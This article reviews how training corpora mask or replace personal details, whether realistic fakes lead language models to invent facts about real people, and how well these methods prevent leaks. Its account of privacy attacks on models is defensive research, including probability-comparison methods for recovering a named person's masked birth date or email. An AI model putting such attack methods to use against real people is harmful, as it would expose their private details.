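# Does replacing personal details in training data with fake ones make language models fabricate facts about real people?

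## How are personal details treated before training?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text called a corpus, which it receives as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, style and many facts, but nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

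Most training text comes from the web and includes personal details, such as names in news reports, phone numbers in advertisements, birth dates in obituaries and email addresses in mailing-list archives. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used pattern-matching rules to search ten corpora for three kinds of detail. The worst case was mC4-en, an English web collection, with an estimated 201 million email addresses, 4 billion phone numbers and 98 million IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). These figures are rough. When the researchers checked a sample of the phone-number matches in mC4-en by hand, only 66 percent were correct. They did not count personal names, which have no fixed pattern to search for.

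Language models can memorize parts of their training data and later reproduce them. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test for this, in which researchers give a model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of memorized passages. Repetition makes the problem worse. Xiong and colleagues recount another experiment in which models generated ten times as much memorized text when developers left duplicates in the training data.

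Developers who want to avoid this can change the text before the model sees it.

### One record, six versions

Take an invented person, Tamsin Orrelby, and a single sentence about her.

| Treatment | Text that reaches the model |
|---|---|
| None | Tamsin Orrelby, born 3 May 1968, lives in Ludlow, works for Farrow Freight and has epilepsy. |
| Masking | [NAME], born [DATE], lives in [TOWN], works for [EMPLOYER] and has [ILLNESS]. |
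| Deletion | (Nothing. The sentences on either side now join up.) |
| Name replacement | Clara Benwick, born 3 May 1968, lives in Ludlow, works for Farrow Freight and has epilepsy. |
| Detail replacement | Tamsin Orrelby, born 19 November 1974, lives in Kendal, works for Hale Textiles and has asthma. |
| Name and detail replacement | Clara Benwick, born 19 November 1974, lives in Kendal, works for Hale Textiles and has asthma. |

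Masking, also called scrubbing, puts a visible blank in place of the detail. Deletion removes the detail, the passage around it or the whole document, and leaves no marker. Replacement, which engineers often call pseudonymization, swaps the detail for a substitute value, or surrogate. The surrogates in all the examples above are realistic. *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP* (2025) similarly distinguishes generic labels from substitutes that keep the text looking realistic.

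The three kinds of replacement differ in whom they misdescribe. Replacing the details produces a false statement about a real person that is indistinguishable from a true one. Replacing the name produces no false statement about Orrelby, but it attributes her epilepsy to Clara Benwick, and there may well be a real Clara Benwick. Surrogates that are ordinary names can easily match a real person's. *Mortgage Language Model* (2025), on a model for the home-loan industry, gives "Michael Smith" as an example of a surrogate. Replacing both the name and the details carries the same risk of misdescribing a namesake, but otherwise describes nobody.

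Text meant for one category can also end up in another, because the software that finds personal details makes mistakes. If a developer means to replace everything but the detector misses the name, the result is detail replacement, with the real Orrelby now described as living in Kendal and having asthma. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on text with placeholders in place of names, estimates from an inspection of 50 documents that its detector caught about 87 percent of the mentions it should have. It also reports that the missed names were more likely to be rare. If that holds for other detectors, accidental detail replacement would mostly affect obscure people, and the rest of the corpus would contain little about them to correct the fake details.

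An original name or detail can get the same substitute each time it appears, or a random one. Suppose Orrelby appears in three documents. Consistent surrogates would make her Clara Benwick in all three, while random surrogates might make her Clara Benwick in one, Joan Pettifer in another and Ruth Amory in the third. Similarly, detail replacement could give her the same false birth date in all three documents or three conflicting ones.

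The amount of text over which a surrogate stays consistent varies considerably. The mortgage developers kept a surrogate constant within one chunk of a document. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes a system that stores each name's surrogate and reuses it for every mention in the corpus. Under a narrower scheme, a name can keep one surrogate within a passage but get random ones across the corpus. Masks can also be consistent. Cohen and colleagues numbered their placeholders, so a person labelled PERSON184 kept that label throughout a document.

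Differential privacy (DP), the other main protection, changes the training procedure, not the text, to limit the influence of any one record.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses "pseudonymisation" more narrowly than engineers do. Under Article 4(5), pseudonymised data cannot be attributed to a particular person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. Whoever holds this key can still link the data to the person. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes such a scheme for computer-security records, which replaces each machine name or network address with a type label followed by eight characters computed with a secret key. A corpus builder who overwrites a phone number with a random one and keeps no list has no such key, but will usually still call the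 result pseudonymized.

### What corpus builders do

The clearest early case of large-scale replacement is the Korean corpus in *KLUE* (2021). Park, Han and colleagues collected about 62 gigabytes of text from news, web pages, an online encyclopedia and public petitions, and searched it for 16 types of personal detail, following guidelines from the Korea Internet and Security Agency. They chose types with a standard written pattern because software can easily find and imitate them. They generated the fakes with Faker, a widely used library for plausible personal data, or at random in the right format. The changes affected 1.2 percent of the corpus. The 16 types included home addresses and national identity numbers, which in Korea begin with the holder's date of birth, but not names. Where one of these details stood next to a name, the name stayed and the detail was replaced, which is detail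 replacement in the full sense.

Park and colleagues also compared the same model trained on original text and on pseudonymized text, using one of their five source collections. With pseudonymized text, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.6 to 78.5 percent. Topic classification scores did not change, and exact-match scores on reading comprehension rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.9. The researchers considered the overall loss in performance minimal. None of the tests required the model to state facts about people, and a model of this type fills in missing words instead of composing answers, so the comparison has little bearing on fabrication.

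Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit argument for realistic fakes in *Common Corpus*, which describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text. They replace personal details with fictitious but realistic values because, they argue, removing the details or replacing them with tags changes the format so much that a model may understand the text less well or handle real details badly later. Their detector, Microsoft's Presidio, at first found phone numbers in only 55 to 60 percent of the texts that had them, and extra patterns raised this to 85 percent. Personal names are not among the details they replace. The collection also includes all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, rewritten as text, so real names appear beside many true statements about the people named.

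Other large open corpora do less, and mostly by masking. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token web collection, released publicly with email addresses and public IP addresses anonymized. FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection, was treated the same way, and *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on it, warns that names and phone numbers may remain. Models trained on these collections inherit such choices. *Apertus* (2025) describes a model whose Swiss developers used both collections and also masked bank account numbers, but exempted mathematics and code, where the rules raise too many false alarms. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that also uses FineWeb-2, and its developers report masking personal details in the text they collected themselves.

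*The German Commons* (2025) replaces personal details with generic values. *Dolma* (2024) uses placeholders on web pages with up to five detected personal details and deletes pages with six or more, on the assumption that a page full of phone numbers probably exposes other things too. *StarCoder* (2023), on a model for programming code, is unusual among large projects in masking names, which required a trained detector in addition to patterns. It also replaces each IP address with one of five synthetic ones.

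Name replacement appears in smaller, more specialized work. It has been customary in medicine for years. For example, the experiments in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) use 928 hospital discharge summaries in which realistic surrogates replace the patients' identifying details. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in CuratorKIT, a software tool that prepares data for the later stages of training. They object to masks because a label such as [PERSON] damages the structure of a document. CuratorKIT keeps a map of originals and fakes for each training sample and wipes it before the next, so that nobody can link a person across samples. By default it replaces names and contact or account numbers but leaves dates alone, since dates matter in contracts. In the Orrelby sentence, it should replace only the name. A clinical setting also replaces dates and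 places, which would leave only the true employer and illness attached to the new name.

A newer method uses one language model to rewrite training text for another. For the medical model in *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), the developers instructed the rewriting model to replace non-medical personal details with varied fictional values and preserve the medical content. This is again close to name replacement, with the illness deliberately left unchanged.

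| Corpus, model or tool | Details treated | What takes their place | Personal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE, Park and colleagues | 16 types with a fixed pattern | Realistic fakes | Untouched |
| Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues | Phone, email, bank account, IP and web addresses | Realistic fakes | Untouched |
| *The German Commons* | The same, plus credit cards | Generic values | Untouched |
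| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Email and public IP addresses | Anonymized values | Untouched |
| *Apertus* | Email and IP addresses, bank accounts | Markers | Untouched |
| *Dolma* | Email, phone, IP addresses | Placeholders, or deletion of the page | Untouched |
| *StarCoder* | Names, emails, keys, passwords, IP addresses | Placeholders; fakes for IP addresses | Masked |
| *Mortgage Language Model* | Over 20 types | Realistic fakes | Replaced |
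| CuratorKIT, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Names, contact and account numbers | Realistic fakes | Replaced |

The leading commercial laboratories disclose much less. In a privacy brochure, OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out sites that mainly aggregate personal data, removes duplicates, and then runs its own tool, Privacy Filter, to mask names, phone numbers, emails and other details before training. The tool is meant to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. OpenAI released a public version on April 22, 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). In the example published with it, the tool masks the names in an email as [PRIVATE_PERSON] and the date of a product launch as [PRIVATE_DATE]. The big open corpora, by contrast, leave private people's names in place.

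A California law on training-data transparency has forced a little more disclosure. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, identified specific datasets in its filing. According to PYMNTS, a business news outlet, both companies acknowledge that their training data may include personal information. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount. Anthropic says that internet text may incidentally contain such information and that the company does not use it to identify or target anyone. These disclosures neither show nor rule out that either company trains on realistic fake details.

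### The worry, and some reasons to doubt it

The case against replacement is that training teaches a model to imitate the replacement tool. Suppose Orrelby's name occurs many times in a corpus, each time followed by a freshly drawn false birth date, and let q(d) be the probability that the tool picks the date d. The average training loss at that point is −Σ q(d) log p(d), where p(d) is the probability the model gives to d after her name. This sum is smallest when p(d) equals q(d) for every date. A model that minimizes the loss will therefore respond to a question about her birth date by drawing a plausible one at random and stating it in a normal, assured sentence. By the same arithmetic, a model trained on masked text will produce a placeholder, which at least shows that something is missing.

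When detection is imperfect, the effect depends on how the surrogates are chosen. Suppose the tool catches 85 percent of the mentions of her birth date, the rate that Langlais and colleagues reached for texts with phone numbers. If each of those mentions gets a random surrogate, the false 85 percent is spread over perhaps 20,000 possible dates, and the true date, at 15 percent, remains the most likely single answer. If they all get the same surrogate, the false date becomes the most likely answer, at 85 percent.

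The harm described so far is limited to people whose details were replaced. The strongest form of the worry is that replacement could also cause false statements about people whose details were never replaced. After training on enough names followed by unrelated details, a model might learn to confidently give a specific detail after any name, whether or not it has learned one.

I would not dismiss this concern, but there are good reasons to doubt it. First, none of the large general corpora in the table above replaces the facts that make up a biography. A model trained on Common Corpus could well attach a false phone number to a real name, but the replacements would not teach it false employers or illnesses. The addresses and identity numbers replaced in KLUE come closest to biographical facts, and all the replacements in that corpus together affected 1.2 percent of the text. When developers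 do replace names, they tend to leave many of the other details true, so any error would be about someone who happens to share the fake name, not the original person.

Models invent facts about real people even when no details in their training text were replaced. If a model has seen Orrelby's name once, in an unaltered sentence, it has probably not retained her birth date, and its best guess is a plausible date based on dates in general. Replacement adds to the problem only if it strengthens this tendency or extends it to people the model would otherwise have described correctly. Later training can also hide the tendency, since developers such as OpenAI train their models to refuse many requests for private information.

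An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by training otherwise identical models on untreated, masked, deleted and replaced text, then counting their false claims about real people. No published study appears to have done this. Park and colleagues compared untreated with replaced text and tested language understanding. Cohen and colleagues compared untreated text with placeholders and measured how often the models declined to answer, but their main comparison didn't include realistic fake details.

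## How well do masking and replacement prevent leaks?

Developers mask or replace personal details so that a model cannot repeat them. This does reduce leaks, but how much depends on how many of the details the software finds and on what an attacker already knows. Any invented facts that result count against this benefit.

### What the detector misses

In both masking and replacement, software tags the personal details in a text and then removes or replaces what it has tagged, as *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes. Names follow no fixed pattern, so finding them requires named-entity recognition, in which a program trained on labelled sentences judges whether a word refers to a person, a place or an organization. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites a recall, the share of real details that a detector finds, of 97 percent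 for names and 80 percent for care unit numbers in clinical notes. Even at 97 percent recall, 30,000 of every million mentions of names would remain in the text.

Some names are much harder to detect than others. For a test called AmBench, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname Adomite, for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put each name into a two-sentence passage that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to list the personal details. Recall was typically 20 to 40 percent lower than for 200 popular American first names. The best model, GPT-5-mini, found 82 percent of the ambiguous names and 99.6 percent of the popular ones. The larger GPT-5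 found 62 percent of the ambiguous names, and only 12 percent of those that resembled minerals. Flair, a conventional name detector, found 76 percent of the ambiguous names.

These cases were chosen to be difficult. Human volunteers recognized only about two-thirds of the ambiguous names, and most names in a real corpus are easier. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. GPT-5-mini's recall rose to 93 percent when it was given a warning about unusual names and a worked example. Still, the errors affect particular people, who have no way of knowing that their names are hard to recognize.

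Whether a name leaks also depends on the kind of error. If a detector mistakes a surname for a company, a tool that also removes company names will still remove it. But the models often left the mineral-like names off their lists, and a name that isn't put in any category stays in the text.

Detectors can also miss details their designers did not plan for. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) points out that software built around American medical privacy rules may overlook bank codes in financial documents. Lukas and colleagues note that no publicly available name detector tags descriptions of a person's appearance, though these can identify someone.

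### Hiding a missed name among fakes

Suppose a clinic's notes mention Tamsin Orrelby six times and the detector misses one. If the other five are masked, hers is the only name left, and any reader can see whose record it is. If each of the five is replaced with a different invented name, the reader sees six names and can't tell which is real. *Deleting vs Replacing Names* gives the example of a patient who visits a clinic with "his wife Margaret". If the patient's name is masked, Margaret is obviously a name the software missed, but if his name is replaced with a realistic one, hers could be invented too.

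Medical researchers call this hiding in plain sight. Stanford's hospital system uses it for clinical notes, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* recommends replacement over removal for the same reason, and adds that replacement gives whoever releases the data plausible deniability about any single record.

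Replacing a name with the same fake throughout a document makes any missed mention easier to spot. If Orrelby becomes Clara Benwick five times and the sixth mention still reads Orrelby, the odd one out is the real name. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which their tool, at each new mention, keeps the current fake with probability one half and otherwise draws a new one. Some fakes then occur several times in a document, so a real name that the tool misses two or three times does not stand out either.

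The researchers counted a document as leaking if a real identifier survived more often than the most repeated fake. They applied this rule to hospital notes with an average of 388 critical identifiers each, assuming the detector misses one identifier in a thousand. Under this rule, 27.1 percent of documents leaked with consistent surrogates and 0.1 percent with the mixed scheme. These figures come from simulated detector errors, and no attacker tried to pick out the real names. An attacker might do better than the rule implies, for example by running a similar detector over the released text and examining what it misses.

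These findings concern people reading the text. A model trained on it effectively pools every mention in the corpus, which can reverse the advice. In the earlier birth-date example, random surrogates left Orrelby's true date as the most common value, while consistent surrogates did not. Under Osborne and colleagues' rule, that makes the random scheme a leak. So for someone who appears often in a corpus, the scheme that best hides her from readers may also best preserve her real details in the model. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it.

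Hiding works because nobody can tell the fakes from the real values, but that would also keep anyone from recognizing that a model's answer about Orrelby came from a fake.

### Measuring memorization with planted secrets

To test what a model has memorized, researchers plant canaries, which are invented secrets inserted into the training text a known number of times. After training, they compare the probability that the model gives to each canary with the probabilities it gives to similar values that were never planted. The usual score is exposure:

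exposure = log₂(|V| + 1) − log₂(rank)

Here |V| is the number of unplanted variants, and rank is the canary's position when all the values are sorted from most to least probable. With 100 variants, a canary at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, log₂ 101 − log₂ 1, or about 6.66 bits. At rank 10, its exposure is 6.66 − 3.32 = 3.34 bits. At rank 50, near the middle, it is about 1 bit, which would suggest that the model has not memorized the canary.

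Cristhian Kapelinski and Diego Kreutz used this measure in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (June 2026), the study of computer-security records mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 3,000 synthetic vulnerability records, to which they had added ten copies each of 20 canaries, such as network addresses and machine names. They trained each model in four set-ups, two of them with differential privacy, on both original and pseudonymized records. They ran each combination three times, producing 96 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model.

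In the pseudonymized records, keyed codes of the form [TYPE_hex] replaced the identifiers. The researchers tested for the original value, to see whether replacement had protected it, and for the code, to see whether the model had memorized that instead. The table gives the average exposure in bits for training without differential privacy.

| Model | Original value, trained on original text | Original value, trained on codes | Reduction | Code, trained on codes |
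|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.39 | 1.31 | 61% | 1.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.36 | 2.60 | 40% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.87 | 2.16 | 56% | 0.99 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.40 | 61% | 1.55 |

Replacement cut the exposure of the original by 40 to 61 percent. In all four training setups, the codes' exposure stayed within 0.65 bits of the chance level, which Kapelinski and Kreutz put at 1 bit.

That chance level of one bit is slightly too low. It is the exposure at the middle rank, but the average over 101 equally likely ranks is about 1.4 bits because the few top ranks score so highly. Compared with that average, the codes look even more like chance, and so do the original values in Gemma and VaultGemma after replacement. Qwen and Llama remain above it. The training records had codes in place of the canaries, so the excess may arise because these models already assigned some strings higher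 probability than others. Identifiers could also have survived in the free-text fields, which the tool did not treat.

The same experiment suggests that some of the protection credited to differential privacy may come from other changes to training. Developers usually apply differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the model and then adding random noise. They also tend to use large batches of examples, so the model is updated less often. Kapelinski and Kreutz separated these effects. Using large batches and a compressed version of the model, without any privacy mechanism, lowered exposure by 36 to 66 percent. Adding differential privacy, at an ε of 8 or 2, did not lower it further by a statistically significant amount.

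The number of updates explained most of the drop. Ordinary training made about 2,400 updates and the large-batch version about 300. Stopping ordinary training after about 300 updates produced 66 to 132 percent of the original drop in exposure, depending on the model, and 100 percent on average. Differential privacy still provides a mathematical guarantee that stopping early does not, but a comparison that ignores the number of updates can make its practical effect look larger than it is.

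These results don't show what happens with realistic fakes. A code such as [IP_ADDRESS_6975bab4] is visibly artificial, and its last eight characters are effectively random. An invented name or birth date is made of familiar pieces and could pass for a real answer, so a model might retain it more easily, and a reader would certainly be more likely to believe it. The canaries also identified machines, not people, so the study didn't measure what the models memorized about people or whether they made false claims about them.

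### An earlier comparison with masking

Lukas and colleagues compared masking with differential privacy three years earlier, using text about real people. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, then attacked the models in three ways. In extraction, the attacker has the model generate text and collects any personal details that appear. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to fill the gap in a sentence such as "John Doe lives in [MASK], England". Inference is the same task, but the attacker has a list of candidates, such as London and Liverpool.

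Differential privacy reduced leakage considerably, but the models still leaked about 3 percent of the personal details. This is partly because the method limits the influence of each record, while one fact can appear in many records. If a group of colleagues exchange emails about Jane Doe's cancer, differential privacy can conceal who wrote each email without preventing the model from leaking the diagnosis. Masking removes the diagnosis or the name from every email where the detector works. Differential privacy and masking made the models worse at predicting text by similar amounts.

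According to Ochs and Habernal's summary of the reconstruction results for people's names, models trained on the original text filled in the correct name up to 18 percent of the time on the court cases and up to 15 percent on the emails. With differential privacy the rate was below 1 percent, and for models trained on masked text it was zero. The zero probably overstates how well masking works, because Lukas and colleagues used automatic taggers to find the personal details they tested. A name that the taggers missed could stay in the training text without counting as a leak.

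The figures for differential privacy call for similar caution. Kapelinski and Kreutz list this study among those that credit the method with a reduction that would be expected from fewer training updates. However, they did not rerun the study, and their own models and data were quite different.

Lukas and colleagues masked everything with the same blank because they considered consistent codes a weaker protection. If a code recurs across many sentences, an attacker can gather everything said about one person, and the combination may reveal who it is. The later study found near-chance exposure of the codes, but this objection still applies because an attacker can link the records whether or not the model memorizes the code.

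### Recovering details that someone has removed

More recent attacks start from a named person. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing synthetic personal details, then tried to recover each person's email address, city or date of birth. Because the details were synthetic, the models could not have learned them in earlier training.

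The attack looks for answers that become more probable when the person's name is included. To find Orrelby's birth date, the attacker collects plausible dates and compares the probability of each one after "The date of birth of Tamsin Orrelby is" with its probability after "The date of birth is". This helps distinguish a memorized date from one that is merely common, which would be probable after either prompt. The attack recovered more details than standard search methods did. An attacker who knew a little about the person's circumstances, such as their symptoms, could do substantially better. The researchers also considered attackers who had the person's complete record with the personal details blanked out.

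The models in this experiment learned from the unmasked conversations. The experiment therefore demonstrates the danger of releasing a redacted document while a model trained on the original is also available. It doesn't establish that masking the training data fails to prevent leaks.

Ochs and Habernal argue that many successful attacks on masked text depend on a model that had already memorized the original, or on information that was public anyway. In one experiment, a GPT model was asked to identify celebrities from descriptions with the personal details removed, and it succeeded 59 percent of the time. Replacing the details with misleading fakes only lowered this to 50 percent. Osborne and colleagues cite the same experiment, with somewhat different figures, as evidence that consistent fakes are inadequate. Ochs and Habernal reply that the model's training data certainly included text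 about these people. An actress can be recognized from a famous film role whatever name and age the description gives her.

They then ran a small test on text that their attacking model was unlikely to have seen: 28 Czech court announcements, which the courts' websites had listed for at most 30 days, and transcripts of 41 little-watched travel videos uploaded after the model's release. They translated the Czech text into English, masked the personal details in both collections and gave the model three guesses per blank. It recovered 19 percent of the blanks in the video transcripts and 5.5 percent in the court announcements. For people's names alone, it recovered 15.5 and 0.8 percent. It never recovered a phone number or an email address. The surrounding text can therefore reveal some masked details, especially in a chatty travel video, but far fewer than the most alarming results suggest.

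Masking and replacement can do little about such clues, which remain in the text around the detail. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) list five kinds of privacy incident involving language models, and only one is the repetition of training data. Others include inferring someone's attributes from innocuous text and assembling scattered public facts, neither of which an exposure score measures.

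### Pseudo-words and realistic fakes

*Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) includes a side experiment that comes closest to testing how well realistic fakes protect privacy. The paper's method, JEPA-Prune, tries to remove memorized names from a model by disabling some of its neurons. To find those neurons, it needs a second model trained on the same records with the real details replaced, and the researchers tried three kinds of replacement. One used pronounceable pseudo-words, turning "Parker Friesen" into "Luleh Adefagam". Another used the Faker library, which gave "Brittney Reeves". A hybrid used pseudo-words for names, streets, cities and companies, and Faker for most other details.

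Shaaban and Elmahallawy then attacked each model by hiding a real name in each of 301 records and ranking 50 candidates for it, so random guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time. A model trained on the original text picked the right name in 11.96 percent of cases. The rate was 1.33 percent with pseudo-words, 2.99 percent with Faker and 4.32 percent with the hybrid. They conclude that realistic surrogates leak more.

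This conclusion rests on only 4, 9 and 13 correct names out of 301, when guessing would give about 6. The Faker result is compatible with chance. The hybrid result is harder to dismiss, but that model had pseudo-words for names, so realistic names cannot explain why it leaked the most names. Some leakage may come from accidental matches. Even after repeated redraws, 1,877 Faker values and 1,845 hybrid values still shared a word with a real detail in the training data. Most of these were common words, such as email domains and state names, which are unlikely to reveal someone's name. The experiment supports little beyond the claim that all three kinds of surrogate leaked far less than the original text.

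Another comparison tested masking and replacement on a larger model. When generating text freely, the model leaked 474 distinct names after training on the original text, 56 after training on masked text, and none after training on text with pseudo-words. Detection probably explains part of the difference between masking and replacement, because the masking relied on an automatic detector, while the pseudo-words replaced the details marked in the dataset's own annotations. The pseudo-word model also had an additional training objective.

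The model trained on pseudo-words also handled ordinary language better than the one trained on masked text. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately, on the parts of unseen records that contained no personal details. Compared with the model trained on the original text, perplexity was 29 percent higher with masking and 7 percent lower with pseudo-words. Pseudo-words may therefore offer much of what developers want from realistic fakes, with less risk of describing a real namesake, because names like Luleh Adefagam are unlikely to belong to anyone.

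## Why do models invent facts about real people, and how often?

Models make false claims about people even when their training data keeps the real personal details. Any harm from replacement adds to those false claims, so it helps to know why they happen and how common they are.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked models about Adam Kalai himself, a researcher at OpenAI. (Hallucination is the usual research term for fabrication.) They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. When they asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different wrong title, and none got the year right. None of the models searched the web.

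The model gave three different dates, so it seems to have been guessing. If its training data had always replaced the real date with the same fake one, it would tend to repeat that date. But if the data had used a random fake date each time, the model could also have given different answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Two years earlier, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well should be expected to make such errors. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birth dates, which nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't apply to sums, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

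The proof also concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in natural text. Ordinary training encourages this because, as Kalai and colleagues show, a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could reduce its training loss just by rescaling them.

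Suppose a fifth of the documents in a corpus each state a fact that appears in no other document. One more document from the same source would then have about a one-in-five chance of stating a fact missing from the corpus, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that aren't in the corpus. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates will be false.

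In symbols, with a probability of at least 99 percent over the possible training sets:

fabrication rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, and C is the model's miscalibration, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones.

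Take 10,000 documents that each state one person's full birth date, and suppose that 2,000 of these dates appear in only one document.

- M is 2,000/10,000 = 0.20.
- With about 20,000 possible dates per person, there are about 20,000 false statements for every true one, so the third term is 300/20,000 = 0.015.
- The last term is 7/√10,000 = 0.07.

For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.20 − 0 − 0.015 − 0.07 = 0.115, so at least 11.5 percent of the birth dates it generates would be false. With a million documents and the same share of dates that appear only once, the last term shrinks to 0.007 and the minimum rises to 17.8 percent. A miscalibration of 0.05 would lower either figure by five percentage points.

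M is a share of documents, not of distinct facts. If the other 8,000 documents gave 2,000 dates four times each, half of the 4,000 distinct dates would appear only once, but M would still be 0.20. The once-seen dates matter because they indicate how many facts the corpus lacks. The bound doesn't imply that the model gets those dates wrong, and it might have memorized all of them.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, that each contains at most one fact, and that everything they state is true. It also assumes that the model writes without a question to answer and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Birth dates don't quite fit this last assumption, because once a document gives Tamsin Orrelby's date, every other date for her is ruled out. Kalai and Vempala allow for such cases by enlarging the third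 term. If half of the people were missing from the corpus, that term would roughly double, from 0.015 to 0.03.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can respond "I don't know". In their example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is only approximately true, and only for large training sets, because their formula subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the 20 percent, where N is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples the subtracted term is about 0.90, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. For 100 million it is about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18 percent. They also prove that the bound is nearly tight, since a calibrated model can have an error rate barely above the share of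 facts that appear once.

In *Innovation* (2026), Das and Srivastava reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions, by considering how often a model produces statements absent from its training data. They show that producing such statements almost always leads to fabrication, at a rate that does not shrink as the corpus grows. A larger corpus helps only if it makes the model produce fewer of these statements.

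These theorems describe fabrication from clean data and can't be applied directly to replaced data. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework counts any statement the source can produce as a fact, even if it is false. If a replacement tool gave Orrelby a false birth date, a model that repeated it would not be fabricating by this definition. Still, the reasoning suggests that random surrogates could increase fabrication. A true date that appears in five documents is a single well-supported fact. If a tool replaces it with a different random date in each document, the training data instead contains five statements that each appear once, which is the pattern associated with guessing.

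### Experiments on invented people

Researchers test these ideas on synthetic biographies because they can control how often each fact appears. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained a very simple model, which predicts each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100 percent, the fabrication rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also increased, which helps explain why fabrication rose only half as fast.

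They then fine-tuned versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 biographies containing a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. In one experiment with the smallest T5 model, about 28 percent of the facts appeared only once. During the last third of training, the researchers repeated a randomly chosen 5 percent of the examples ten times, and fabrication fell by roughly 40 percent. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts and so generating them more often in place of guesses.

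Late repetition, which worked for T5, increased fabrication in GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition at the start of training reduced GPT-2's fabrication by 8 to 10 percent. Fabrication here also means false statements in freely generated text. A model can improve on this measure by talking more about the people it knows, which wouldn't help someone who asks it about Orrelby. Miao and Kearns tested answers to direct prompts separately. Accuracy on those stayed at about its earlier level with the intervention, while a model trained without it kept slowly improving.

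Since models also memorize repeated text more readily, a measure that reduces fabrication may increase leaks of personal details.

Even frequent repetition doesn't guarantee that a model learns a fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 30 percent of the mixture, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them. At 40 percent, it answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly. Longer training barely helped below a threshold share of biographies. At 20 percent, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero.

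The researchers attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by storing what best helps it predict the whole corpus, which may not include facts about individuals. They found the same kind of threshold in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and it was lower for larger models. The once-seen share is therefore only a minimum, because a small model may also have to guess about people whom its training text mentions many times.

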